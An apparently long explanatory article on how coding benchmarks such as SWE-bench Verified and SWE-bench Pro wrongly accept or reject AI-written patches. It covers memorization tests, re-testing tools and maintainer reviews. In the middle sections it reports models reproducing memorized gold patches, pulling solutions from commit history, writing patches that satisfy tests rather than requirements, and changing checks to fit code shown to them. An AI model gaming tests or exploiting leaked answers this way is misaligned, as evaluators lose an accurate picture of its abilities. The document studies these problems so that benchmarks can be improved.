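To test how widely models have memorized SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the gold patch and the tests, and it prompted for details that the other model had not been given. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer. All three models reproduced parts of the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash did so for a Django task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to astropy, including the developers' comment above it.

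These tests show that the models remember some solutions, but not how often a model passes because it remembers one, since it may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence because a model would not have arrived at that name through skill alone.

Memory of this kind is hard to detect in a finished patch, because a model needs to remember only one name to pass a strict test and can write the rest in its own way. Jiang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's successful patches on Doc2Feat-Bench with the gold patches and found an average text similarity of 0.48, where identical texts score 1. They take this as a sign that the model was not simply copying, but a patch with that score could still contain a remembered name. Jiang and colleagues also mask links and pull request numbers in the description, which would not stop a model from recalling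 a parameter it had read about in release notes.

A model that doesn't remember the later code can get the same advantage by finding it, with all the required names, in the project's commit history. According to The Decoder, some models did this on SWE-bench Pro.

Both routes complicate the experiments that vary the description. A model that already knows `edit_only` gains nothing when the description mentions it, so its score barely changes between the two versions of the description. Researchers could mistake this for proof that the tests check only what the description states. To find out how many correct patches the tests would reject, they would have to cut off access to later versions of the code and use either models trained before the features existed or private code, such as the start-up projects in SWE-bench Pro.

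## New tests run on patches that had passed

Researchers can also look for wrong verdicts by running new tests on patches that passed. This finds false accepts and gives *w*, the share of passing patches that are wrong. When a patch fails a new test, someone has to decide whether the patch breaks a requirement or the test requires too much. Methods published since 2024 differ mainly in how they decide this. The early ones used only SWE-bench and its subsets, so their results are mostly about bug fixes.

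### Judging patches by reading them

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) reviewed 251 patches by hand instead of writing new tests. GPT-4 had written the patches using the SWE-agent harness, and all of them had passed their SWE-bench tests. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch and the issue, and the whole group discussed any disagreements.

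| Judgment | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong fix | 32 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 |
| Changes in other files or functions than the gold patch | 9 |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 |

They blamed weak tests for the first three groups, which make up 78 patches, or 31% of the total. Their best-known result is that the resolved rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests explain less than half of that fall. The lower figure also excludes the 82 patches whose solution the model could have copied, though a copied solution can be correct, and another 35 tasks whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Excluding only the 78 weak-test patches would have lowered the rate to 9.07%.

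Judging code by reading it is also unreliable. A patch that changes a different file from the gold patch may still solve the problem. One of the study's examples of a wrong fix also appears to be correct. The web framework Django has a kind of set that remembers the order of its members, and the task was to add a small feature for going through it backwards. Aleithan and colleagues rejected the model's patch because it reversed only the keys of the dictionary that holds the members, whereas the gold patch reversed the dictionary itself. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should give the same result, which the researchers could have checked by running both.

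### Tests that separate two patches

Wang and colleagues ran the patches. Their tool, PatchDiff, searches for a test on which a model's patch and the gold patch behave differently:

1. It runs the developers' tests and records which function calls lead to the code that either patch changed. From this record it selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly.
2. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, with the instruction to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
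3. It runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes all 20 times and the other fails at least once.

Wang and colleagues ran PatchDiff on 877 passing patches that three tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified. It found a separating test for 260 of them, or 29.6%. They could also try two ordinary test generators, which are designed to run as much of the code as possible, on 133 of the patches. Those generators found no separating tests, while PatchDiff found one for 56 of the 133.

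A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and concluded that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issues did not specify which of the differing behaviors was right. In one of these issues, the charting library matplotlib crashed when a program tried to save a figure, because it could not save the canvas, the part that draws the figure on the screen. One tool's patch saved and loaded the figure without its canvas, while the gold patch made the canvas available again after loading. Nothing in the issue shows whether users need the canvas at that point.

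If 28.6% of all 260 patches were wrong, that would be about 74 patches. Wang and colleagues add 23 patches that failed only on the project's other tests, and estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong. Counting every undecided patch as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%. Either figure could still be too low, because PatchDiff may not have found a separating test for some wrong patches.

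The undecided cases are a consequence of starting from the gold patch, which contains choices that the description left open. In the JSON export example, the gold patch puts each record on its own line, although the description doesn't require this. Suppose that patch A, which is correct, writes them all on one line. A tool that looks for differences from the gold patch could then produce either of these tests:

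```python
def test_json_layout():
    text = export.to_json(["item"], [["pen"], ["cup"]])
    assert text == '[{"item": "pen"},\n{"item": "cup"}]'

def test_json_quotation_mark():
    text = export.to_json(["item"], [['3" nail']])
    assert json.loads(text) == [{"item": '3" nail'}]
```

Patch A fails the first test because of its layout. Patch C fails the second because it produces invalid JSON when a cell contains a quotation mark. Only the second test is fair, but running the tests cannot show this, because both pass with the gold patch and fairness depends on the task description.

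### Tests added once for each task

A reviewer has to repeat PatchDiff's manual step for every new patch. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead strengthens a task's tests once and then applies them to every patch. GPT-4o received the issue, the original test patch and an outline of the project. It chose where new tests should go, then wrote 61 versions of them for each task, most with settings that made its output more varied. The team ran these tests on the gold patch and on patches that had passed. When the results differed, two researchers examined the case and decided whether the original tests were at fault.

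Researchers found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. One task, from the charting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test left out values in both columns at once. One tool's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new test with missing data in only one column.

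On the 26 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) failed the new tests. These tasks were already known to have weak tests, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark.

The study's total of 345 wrong patches includes some that the new tests did not find. For some Django tests, the log that SWE-bench's grading script reads has a comment between the test's name and its result. In one case, the script read the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting this kind of error changed the test lists for 271 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 patches that should have failed. These were nearly half of the 169 wrong patches that the new tests and the corrected script together found in that benchmark.

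GPT-4o had to guess where future patches might go wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 more help with this. In the first of the method's two stages, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, then tries to remove any checks that only the gold patch would pass, such as one for the exact wording of an error message. The tool also finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests for any that the existing tests do not run.

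A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so the second stage uses altered versions of the gold patch. GPT-5 writes versions that contain a subtle error but pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch. If a faulty version passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If a version that the models voted correct fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

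Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and at least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The elaborate parts of the method contributed less than this might suggest:

| Tests | Tasks with a rejected patch | Average fall in score |
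|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests aimed at faulty versions | 251 | 14.6 points |

About 70% of the fall in scores came from the initial tests, before the tool had looked for unused lines or written faulty versions.

The main risk is that the new tests are too strict. The researchers read the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that still required incidental details of the gold patch, despite the steps meant to prevent this. They corrected these tests by hand, and the 2,184 rejections come from the corrected version. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches.

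Some rejections are still debatable. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The gold patch converted the password to text first, but 25 patches did not, and they failed a new test that used a number as the password. Whether they were wrong depends on whether Django should accept a password that isn't text. Two of the researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The sorting had no category for correct patches, so it doesn't show how many rejections were mistaken.

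### Tests written for one patch and judged again

Yao and colleagues designed TestJack to look at each patch before writing a test for it, and to take the requirement from the task description instead of the gold patch. An AI agent receives the description, the benchmark's tests, the gold patch and a model's patch that has passed. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The agent makes three copies of the project, one with the model's patch, one with the gold patch and one with neither. The last copy shows which of the benchmark's tests pass even if nobody does the task.
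2. It divides the description into separate requirements. For each one, it notes whether the benchmark's tests cover it and whether the patch appears to meet it.
3. It looks for likely faults, for instance in parts of the patch that the benchmark's tests never run.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the requirement in question. The test must pass with the gold patch and fail with the model's patch. The agent has up to three rounds to find such a test.
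5. A second agent compares the test with the description and disregards what the gold patch does. It rejects the test if the description does not require the behaviour that the test checks.

TestJack refutes the patch if the patch fails at least one test that the second agent accepted. Running the tests with the gold patch guards against tests with mistaken expected results. The second judgment guards against tests like `test_json_layout`, which would pass step 4 but should fail step 5. `test_json_quotation_mark` should pass both steps.

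Yao and colleagues applied this procedure to 4,487 passing attempts by recent versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini on five benchmarks. TestJack refuted 1,545 of the attempts, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Resolved rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
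| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the refuted attempts. Yao and colleagues describe it as 113 tasks written from scratch, with handwritten tests meant to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. Without DeepSWE, the share of attempts refuted would be 18.6%.

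SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro allow a closer comparison because GPT-5.6-sol made all the attempts on both, in the same harness. The share of patches refuted was nearly four times as high on SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks require larger changes and include more than bug fixes. Its descriptions also list many requirements that no test checks, so a patch has more ways to be wrong and still pass. The model may also have memorized more of the solutions to SWE-bench Verified, which would make its patches there more like the gold patches.

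One of the refuted attempts was at a SWE-bench Pro feature that would have Navidrome, a music server, keep a list of each album's image files so that music players could show alternative covers. The description required a new database column for the file paths and a full rescan of the music collection once the column existed. The developers had changed only one assertion in their tests, which now checked that a scan of one folder finds the file `cover.jpg`. The model's patch found the file and gave albums a field for the paths, but it never created the database column. It passed the tests even though Navidrome could not save the paths.

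TestJack's new test set up a temporary database with Navidrome's own upgrade program and checked that the column existed. The test passed with the gold patch and failed with the model's. The benchmark's test had run only 6.7% of the lines the model added. The failure is hard to dispute because the description states the requirement and the feature cannot work without it.

In some other refuted attempts, the model wrote its patch to satisfy the tests rather than the description. TestJack can refute a patch without showing this, as long as it finds a requirement that the patch breaks.

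The main uncertainty is whether the description requires what each new test checks. Running the test proves that the model's patch and the gold patch behave differently, but GPT-5.5 judges whether that difference matters. Both the agent that writes the test and the agent that reviews it use GPT-5.5, so the reviewer may repeat the writer's misreading of a description.

### What the corrected rate leaves out

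The corrected rate of 33.2% leaves out the refuted attempts but doesn't add back correct attempts that the benchmark wrongly rejected, because TestJack doesn't examine the 4,375 of 8,862 attempts that failed the benchmark's tests. All of those still count as wrong.

The earlier formula shows how much this matters. With *v* for the share of failing attempts that are correct, the true success rate is

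c = 0.332 + 0.494*v*

If every refutation is right and TestJack missed no wrong patches, the true rate is at least 33.2%. Missed wrong patches would lower that minimum, and mistaken refutations would raise it. Under the same assumptions, the true rate would be 38.1% if 10% of failing attempts were correct. If 35% were correct, it would be 50.6%, the same as the original score, because the false accepts and false rejects would cancel out.

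*v* is probably above zero on SWE-bench Pro, since OpenAI's reviewers judged about 30% of its public tasks to be broken, partly because of tests that are too strict. That percentage doesn't give a value for *v*, however. The fall from 51.4% to 36.4% therefore shows how many passes TestJack rejected, but GPT-5.6-sol's true success rate on these tasks remains unknown.

### Sharing tests between patches

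Auditing every attempt in full is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant. An agent first compares the description with the benchmark's tests and, without looking at any model's patch, writes tests for requirements the benchmark's tests don't cover. TestJack runs these new tests on all the passing patches for the task. It then picks a random patch that still passes, audits it in full, and runs any accepted tests on the other patches that still pass. It audits up to three patches per task this way.

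A task from DeepSWE shows how the two steps complement each other. Models had to add a store for cookies, the small pieces of data that websites keep in a browser, to the Python library httpx, and 42 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. The description listed the kinds of data from which a program could fill the store, but those tests covered all but one. Two new tests, one for the missing kind and one for a similar gap, showed that 11 of the 42 attempts were wrong.

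The three audits then led to tests that refuted 13 more patches. One patch copied cookies from an older store with a function that ignored their security setting, so a cookie reserved for encrypted connections could be sent over an unencrypted one. The benchmark's tests copied only an ordinary cookie and checked the security setting only on cookies that had not been copied, so they missed the fault. An agent that had not seen this patch would have had little reason to test copying a cookie with that setting.

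On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, the cheaper variant cost 84.6% less than the full audit. Yao and colleagues measured it by its agreement with the full audit:

| | Refuted by full audit | Not refuted by full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by cheaper variant | about 916 | about 947 |
| Not refuted by cheaper variant | about 349 | about 719 |

The cheaper variant refuted 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted. Its precision was 49.2%, meaning that the full audit had refuted only about half of the attempts that the cheaper variant refuted. The other half were not necessarily correct, because the full audit can miss incorrect attempts.

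Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear task descriptions. A test from one patch's audit is run automatically on every other patch, and nobody judges again whether each failure is fair. If the test rests on a doubtful reading of the description, dozens of patches can fail because of it. Yao and colleagues found such doubtful requirements in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

One of these tasks involved Textual, a library for programs that run in a text terminal. The task was to add a flag showing whether a log window was following the newest entries. The description didn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling was off. The gold patch set it to false in that case, while all 30 attempts set it to true because an empty window is already at its end. All 30 failed a new test based on the gold patch. Under Yao and colleagues' own rule, this requirement is ambiguous because the description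 doesn't state it and most models skipped it.

The precision may also be low because the full audit missed real faults. The full audit examines each patch separately and stops after three rounds, whereas the cheaper variant can use a test prompted by a mistake in another patch. If many of the 947 extra refutations are correct, the full audit's 34.4% is too low. Yao and colleagues do not report how many are correct.

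In the same study, SWE-ABS refuted only 248 attempts across the three benchmarks. It found 9.9% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted, with a precision of 50.4%. TestJack's first-step tests, written without seeing a patch, found 13.4%. Seeing the patches therefore made a large difference. However, the comparison favours TestJack, because the full audit used as the standard follows the same procedure as the cheaper variant's second step.

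### Different counts for one benchmark

All these methods have been tried on patches for SWE-bench Verified, and the results vary widely:

| Method | Source of the patches | Passing patches | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Aleithan and colleagues | GPT-4 in SWE-agent | 112 | 22.3% |
| PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues | Three tools | 877 | 11.0% (estimate) |
| UTBoost's tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 30 systems | 11,041 | 1.0% |
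| SWE-ABS, Yu, Cao and colleagues | The same 30 systems | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| TestJack, Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol | 805 | 7.6% |

Of the same set of patches that had passed, 1.0% failed UTBoost's new tests and 19.8% failed those from SWE-ABS, so the difference comes only from the tests. A low failure rate can mean that the new tests were also weak.

The gap between SWE-ABS and TestJack is harder to explain. GPT-5.6-sol may write better patches than the older systems, or may have memorized more of the gold patches. SWE-ABS may also reject more correct patches, because it has no separate step where someone checks each failed test against the issue. Nobody has published results for both methods on the same SWE-bench Verified patches.

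TestJack's count may also be lower because its rule excuses unstated requirements that most models skip. A model counts as skipping a requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail the test for it. On SWE-bench Verified, the only model was GPT-5.6-sol, with two attempts per task. Applied literally, the rule would excuse both attempts if they passed the benchmark's tests and then failed the same new test for an unstated requirement. It would refute a patch over such a requirement only if the model's other attempt had met it.

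### How well models write tests from a description

The newer methods depend on a language model to turn a requirement into a fair test. *SPECGUARDBENCH* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability on 30 features from FeatureBench. Claude Opus 5 split the feature descriptions into single requirements and, for each one, wrote a faulty version of the gold patch that broke only that requirement. The researchers kept a faulty version only if it passed all of the feature's FeatureBench tests and GPT-5.6-sol confirmed the fault.

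This process produced 291 requirements, each with a faulty version that passes the original tests. One comes from the astronomy library astropy, where a function must raise an error if its input is anything other than a cosmological model, a string or `None`. The faulty version also accepts numbers, but it passes because none of the FeatureBench tests use a number as input.

These cases show that a feature's tests can be too weak even when there are many, as FeatureBench tasks have dozens of fail-to-pass tests on average. Claude introduced the faults on purpose, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often a model's patch would have such a fault.

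Zhong and colleagues then gave four AI agents one requirement at a time, along with the project and the gold patch. Each agent had to write a check for the requirement and inputs to run it on. A good check rejects the faulty version but accepts the gold patch and at least one other version that meets the requirement.

| Agent | Rejected the faulty version | Rejected an acceptable version | Made no mistake |
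|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

The middle column does not directly measure false rejects in a benchmark, because Claude wrote the other acceptable versions to break a neighbouring requirement. A check for one requirement should accept these versions, but a benchmark that grades the whole feature should reject them. Rejecting the gold patch is more clearly a mistake. On a subset of 100 requirements, this happened for 4% with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, 15% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and none with GLM-5.3.

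On the same subset, Zhong and colleagues also showed the agents the faulty version in place of the gold patch. They didn't tell the agents whether the code was right, but told them to follow the description. The agents' checks rejected the gold patch for 12% to 41% of the requirements, and the share without any mistake fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 52% to 21%. When its check rejected the code it had been shown, Claude usually concluded that the check was wrong and changed it to fit the code.

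PatchDiff and SWE-ABS both show the gold patch to the model that writes the tests, and TestJack's first agent can read it too. If the model copies an incidental choice from the gold patch into a test, the gold patch will pass, so running the test on the gold patch cannot reveal the mistake. TestJack's second agent is meant to catch such tests by comparing them with the description, but SpecGuardBench does not measure how well a model reviews tests that another agent wrote.

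## What the regression tests catch and miss

Most of the new tests in these studies check the behaviour that a task asks for. The pass-to-pass (P2P) tests check whether a patch breaks other parts of the project, which can happen even when it does everything the task asks. An empty patch passes all the P2P tests, so passing them doesn't show that a patch has added the feature.

A model that can run commands can try most P2P tests before it submits its patch, so it is more likely to avoid a P2P failure than an F2P failure.

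### Regression pass rates

Jiang and colleagues report a regression pass rate, which is the share of tasks where a model's patch passes every P2P test. Here are their results for six models in the OpenHands harness on Doc2Feat-Bench Verified, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks out of 114:

| Model | Tasks resolved | Patches that could be applied | Tasks with every P2P test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
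| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 78 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 62 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 72 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 75 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 74 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 54 | 53 |

In OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved no tasks but had the second-highest regression pass rate, 61.40%, mostly because it changed so little of the code. It could rarely call OpenHands' tools in the required format. On one astropy task, it wrote a command as plain text instead of JSON and repeated the mistake until the context window was full. In the RAIM system, the same model resolved 45 of these tasks.

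Gemini passed every P2P test in 70 tasks, but only 62 of its patches could be applied, so at least eight tasks without an applied patch must have counted as passes. In total, 52 tasks had no applied patch. Depending on how many of them counted as passes, between 18 and 62 of the applied patches passed. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they counted these tasks, so we can't tell from the pass rate how often Gemini's patches broke existing behavior. Claude's figures have the same problem, with 79 passes but only 78 applied patches.

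The rates are easier to interpret for Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed series of steps, because nearly all its patches could be applied. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 32 of the 114 tasks and passed every P2P test in 91. Of the 82 failures, 59 passed every P2P test and failed only F2P tests. The P2P tests could have changed the verdict on at most 23 tasks, and on fewer if some of those patches also failed an F2P test.

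### Which old tests the benchmarks run

SWE-bench and Doc2Feat-Bench take their P2P tests from the files that the original pull request changed, so whether they detect damage can depend on how the developers organized their tests. In the JSON export example, patch D breaks CSV export and fails because the CSV tests are in the same file as the new JSON tests. If the developers had put the JSON tests in a new file, the task would have had no P2P tests, and patch D would have counted as resolved. This may happen more often with features than with bug fixes, since a new component often gets its own test file.

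The developers' choice of files also fits their own solution. Yu and colleagues point out that pull-request tests are written to check one particular patch, not to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones. A model may add the feature in a different part of the project and break something there, where the developers had no reason to change any tests.

FeatureBench instead uses up to five test files chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues exclude any file that tests the same main functions or classes as the F2P file, because removing the feature would make that file's tests fail too. The remaining files can reveal broken code far from the feature, but the exclusion removes some of the tests closest to it.

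A sample of five files can also miss a lot in a large project. If a project has 100 eligible test files and a patch's damage would show up in only one of them, the sample has a 5% chance of including that file. If the damage would show up in ten files, the chance of including at least one is still only 42%.

The number of tests is a poor measure of this risk. FeatureBench tasks that extend an existing project average 302 tests, about 239 of them P2P, compared with about 112 P2P tests in SWE-bench. But hundreds of tests in five files may all check the same few parts of a project.

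### Running the rest of the test suite

Wang and colleagues measured what SWE-bench Verified misses because it runs only the touched test files. For each of the 877 passing patches from their PatchDiff study, they ran all of the project's available test files, once with the model's patch and once with the gold patch. They looked for tests that failed with the model's patch but passed with the gold patch. To exclude unstable tests, they reran each one 20 more times with the gold patch. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line.

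| Tool | Passing patches | Failed on the wider suite | Resolved rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% → 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% → 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% → 49.2% |

68 patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the resolved rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The benchmark missed these failures because the tests that reveal them were in files the original pull requests had not changed.

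One of the 68 patches was for the web framework Django. The task was to save session data, which a website keeps about a visitor between pages, in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed an existing test of `_legacy_decode`, the function that reads the older format. The patch apparently wrote data that this function could not read, so a website using both could lose its visitors' sessions.

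Wang and colleagues count all 68 patches as wrong, assuming that every old test the gold patch passes is a fair requirement. The 7.8% figure also comes mostly from bug fixes. The share could well be higher for features, because their patches are larger and affect more of the project. Gold patches in Doc2Feat-Bench change an average of 2.65 files in 10.3 places, compared with 1.66 files and 4.1 places in SWE-bench.

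Even the wider suite misses some damage. PatchDiff's generated tests helped Wang and colleagues confirm that 22 patches were wrong, and 11 of these had passed all the developers' tests. Of the 22 patches, 11 did what the issue asked but broke something unrelated to it. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run all developer tests by default and leave out only those that don't check what the program does.

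### How new features break old ones

Jiang and colleagues examined 160 failed attempts at Doc2Feat-Bench tasks and found that in 63 of them (39.38%), the model had directly altered an existing feature to create the new one. They note that such edits can break P2P tests but don't report how many of the 63 did, so the figure can't be used as a rate of broken code.

The main example is the task pylint-7869. Pylint lists the problems it finds in Python code under a header with each module's name, and the task was to add an option that hides these headers. Pylint has a separate class, called a reporter, for each output style. The developers added a new reporter, `NoHeaderReporter`. DeepSeek-V3, working in Agentless, instead changed the functions of the existing `ColorizedTextReporter`.

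The patch passed every fail-to-pass test, so the new option worked in the cases those tests covered. But it failed many pass-to-pass tests because it changed output that existing users rely on. A benchmark without pass-to-pass tests would have accepted the patch, and Zhou and colleagues report that SWE-Dev, another benchmark for feature development, has none.

Jiang and colleagues blame the model's poor understanding of the project's architecture. A simpler explanation is that the model may not have run the existing tests, or may have ignored the results. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, and newer ones that routinely run a project's tests may make this mistake less often.

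### When old behaviour should change

P2P tests can also be too strict, because a new feature sometimes has to change what the program did before. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE-Bench*, a benchmark of 528 feature additions, divide each gold patch into steps of five kinds. One kind changes existing behaviour, and another deprecates or replaces it. (To deprecate a function is to warn users that a later version will remove it.)

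Benchmark builders don't decide which old behaviour a feature may change. The P2P list simply protects whatever the developers' solution happened to preserve. Suppose that the project in the JSON example has a function that lists the available export formats, along with this old test:

```python
def test_formats():
    assert export.formats() == ["csv"]
```

The task description asks for JSON export but doesn't mention the list of formats. The status of the test then depends on what the developers did:

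| Gold patch | Old test | Where the test ends up | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't add JSON to the list | Unchanged | P2P | A patch that adds it fails |
| Adds JSON to the list | Updated to expect both formats | F2P | A patch that doesn't add it fails |
| Adds JSON to the list | Left as it was, so it now fails | On neither list | A patch may do either |

In the first row, a model that sensibly adds JSON to the list fails a regression test that expects a result that is now out of date. The usual check with the gold patch can't reveal this, because the gold patch passes. In the third row, SWE-bench drops the test. This is fair to models that add JSON to the list, but the dropped test might also have caught a real fault. FEA-Bench would drop the whole task, because it requires every test to pass with the gold patch.

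Reviewers have paid less attention to overly strict P2P tests than to overly strict F2P tests. OpenAI's developers rated whether the F2P tests of SWE-bench tasks would reject valid solutions, but had no such scale for P2P tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR in which project maintainers reviewed patches, relies on that screening. It assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails SWE-bench Verified's tests, which METR considers reasonable partly because people had screened the tests. That screening could have missed an overly strict P2P test like `test_formats`.

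### Unstable tests and faulty environments

Some tests pass or fail at random, for instance because they depend on timing or on the order in which parallel jobs finish. If such a test happens to pass both with and without the gold patch, it becomes a P2P test. It will then sometimes fail on correct patches, and even on an empty patch, which can't have broken anything.

Repeated runs help to find these tests. If a test fails at random with probability *p* in each run, it passes *k* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*:

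| Chance of failing in one run | Passes 2 runs | Passes 5 runs | Passes 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

A test that fails one time in ten often passes both of the usual runs. The 20 extra runs by Wang and colleagues would expose most such tests, but would miss most tests that fail one time in a hundred. These rarer failures matter when the P2P list is long. If ten P2P tests each had an independent 1% chance of failing, they would reject about 10% of correct patches.

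Deng and colleagues dropped every task with inconsistent results from SWE-bench Pro. This stops unstable tests from counting against models, but it may remove a whole task because of one bad test. Dropping only that test would keep the task, but one piece of old behaviour would no longer be checked.

Faults in the test environment can look like regressions too. Jiang and colleagues found that some projects didn't specify exact library versions, so the installer fetched newer ones in which functions had changed or disappeared, and the projects failed to build or run. The researchers fixed these installations by hand and saved each fix as a command that a script could repeat.

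The effect of such a fault depends on when it occurs. If it is present while the builders sort the tests, the affected tests fail both with and without the gold patch and are left off the lists. The benchmark then checks less old behaviour, and the scores don't show this. If the fault appears later, the affected P2P tests fail for every patch, and the benchmark counts those failures against the model.

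Many benchmark builders save the project and its libraries together in a Docker image, a stored copy of a working environment, so that neither changes later. For RACE-Bench, Liu and colleagues made one image for each stable release of a project. They discarded every candidate whose setup failed or that had no fail-to-pass test, which left 580 of 2,931 candidates.

People running a benchmark can check for remaining faults by grading two patches whose results are known in advance. The gold patch should pass every test, and an empty patch should pass every P2P test. If either fails a P2P test, the cause is an unstable test or a faulty environment. On Doc2Feat-Bench Verified, an empty patch should have a P2P pass rate of 100%. Grading one for all 114 tasks would also show how far Gemini's 61.40% falls below the actual rate.

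## What project maintainers say about passing patches

Maintainers reviewing a pull request can notice faults that no test covers, but they also judge whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have merged only about 40% of them without changes.

### A blind review

Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and the documentation generator Sphinx, reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 passing patches, so the other 31 are probably failing patches that the maintainers reviewed as a separate check.

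METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub. The maintainers reviewed it much as they would any pull request, without being told who or what had written it. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They saw several patches for the same task, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

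Maintainers also sometimes disagree with each other about what good code is. To measure this, METR included in the review 47 gold patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

### Adjusting for the human baseline

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

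The division assumes that maintainers refuse 32% of mergeable patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept an unmergeable one. In the earlier formula for the score, this means *r* = 0.32 and *a* = 0. If maintainers accept some unmergeable patches, the adjusted scores are too high.

| Average over the five models | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the patch passes the tests | about 58% | about 58% |
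| Tasks where maintainers also accept it | about 23% | about 34% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

METR reports the two gaps, and the other figures are calculated from those gaps and the 68% baseline. By this calculation, maintainers would reject about 42% of passing patches after the adjustment, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The adjusted gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, but this excludes uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 gold patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. A gap appears in all three projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

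The evidence on progress over time is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be zero. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are included. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

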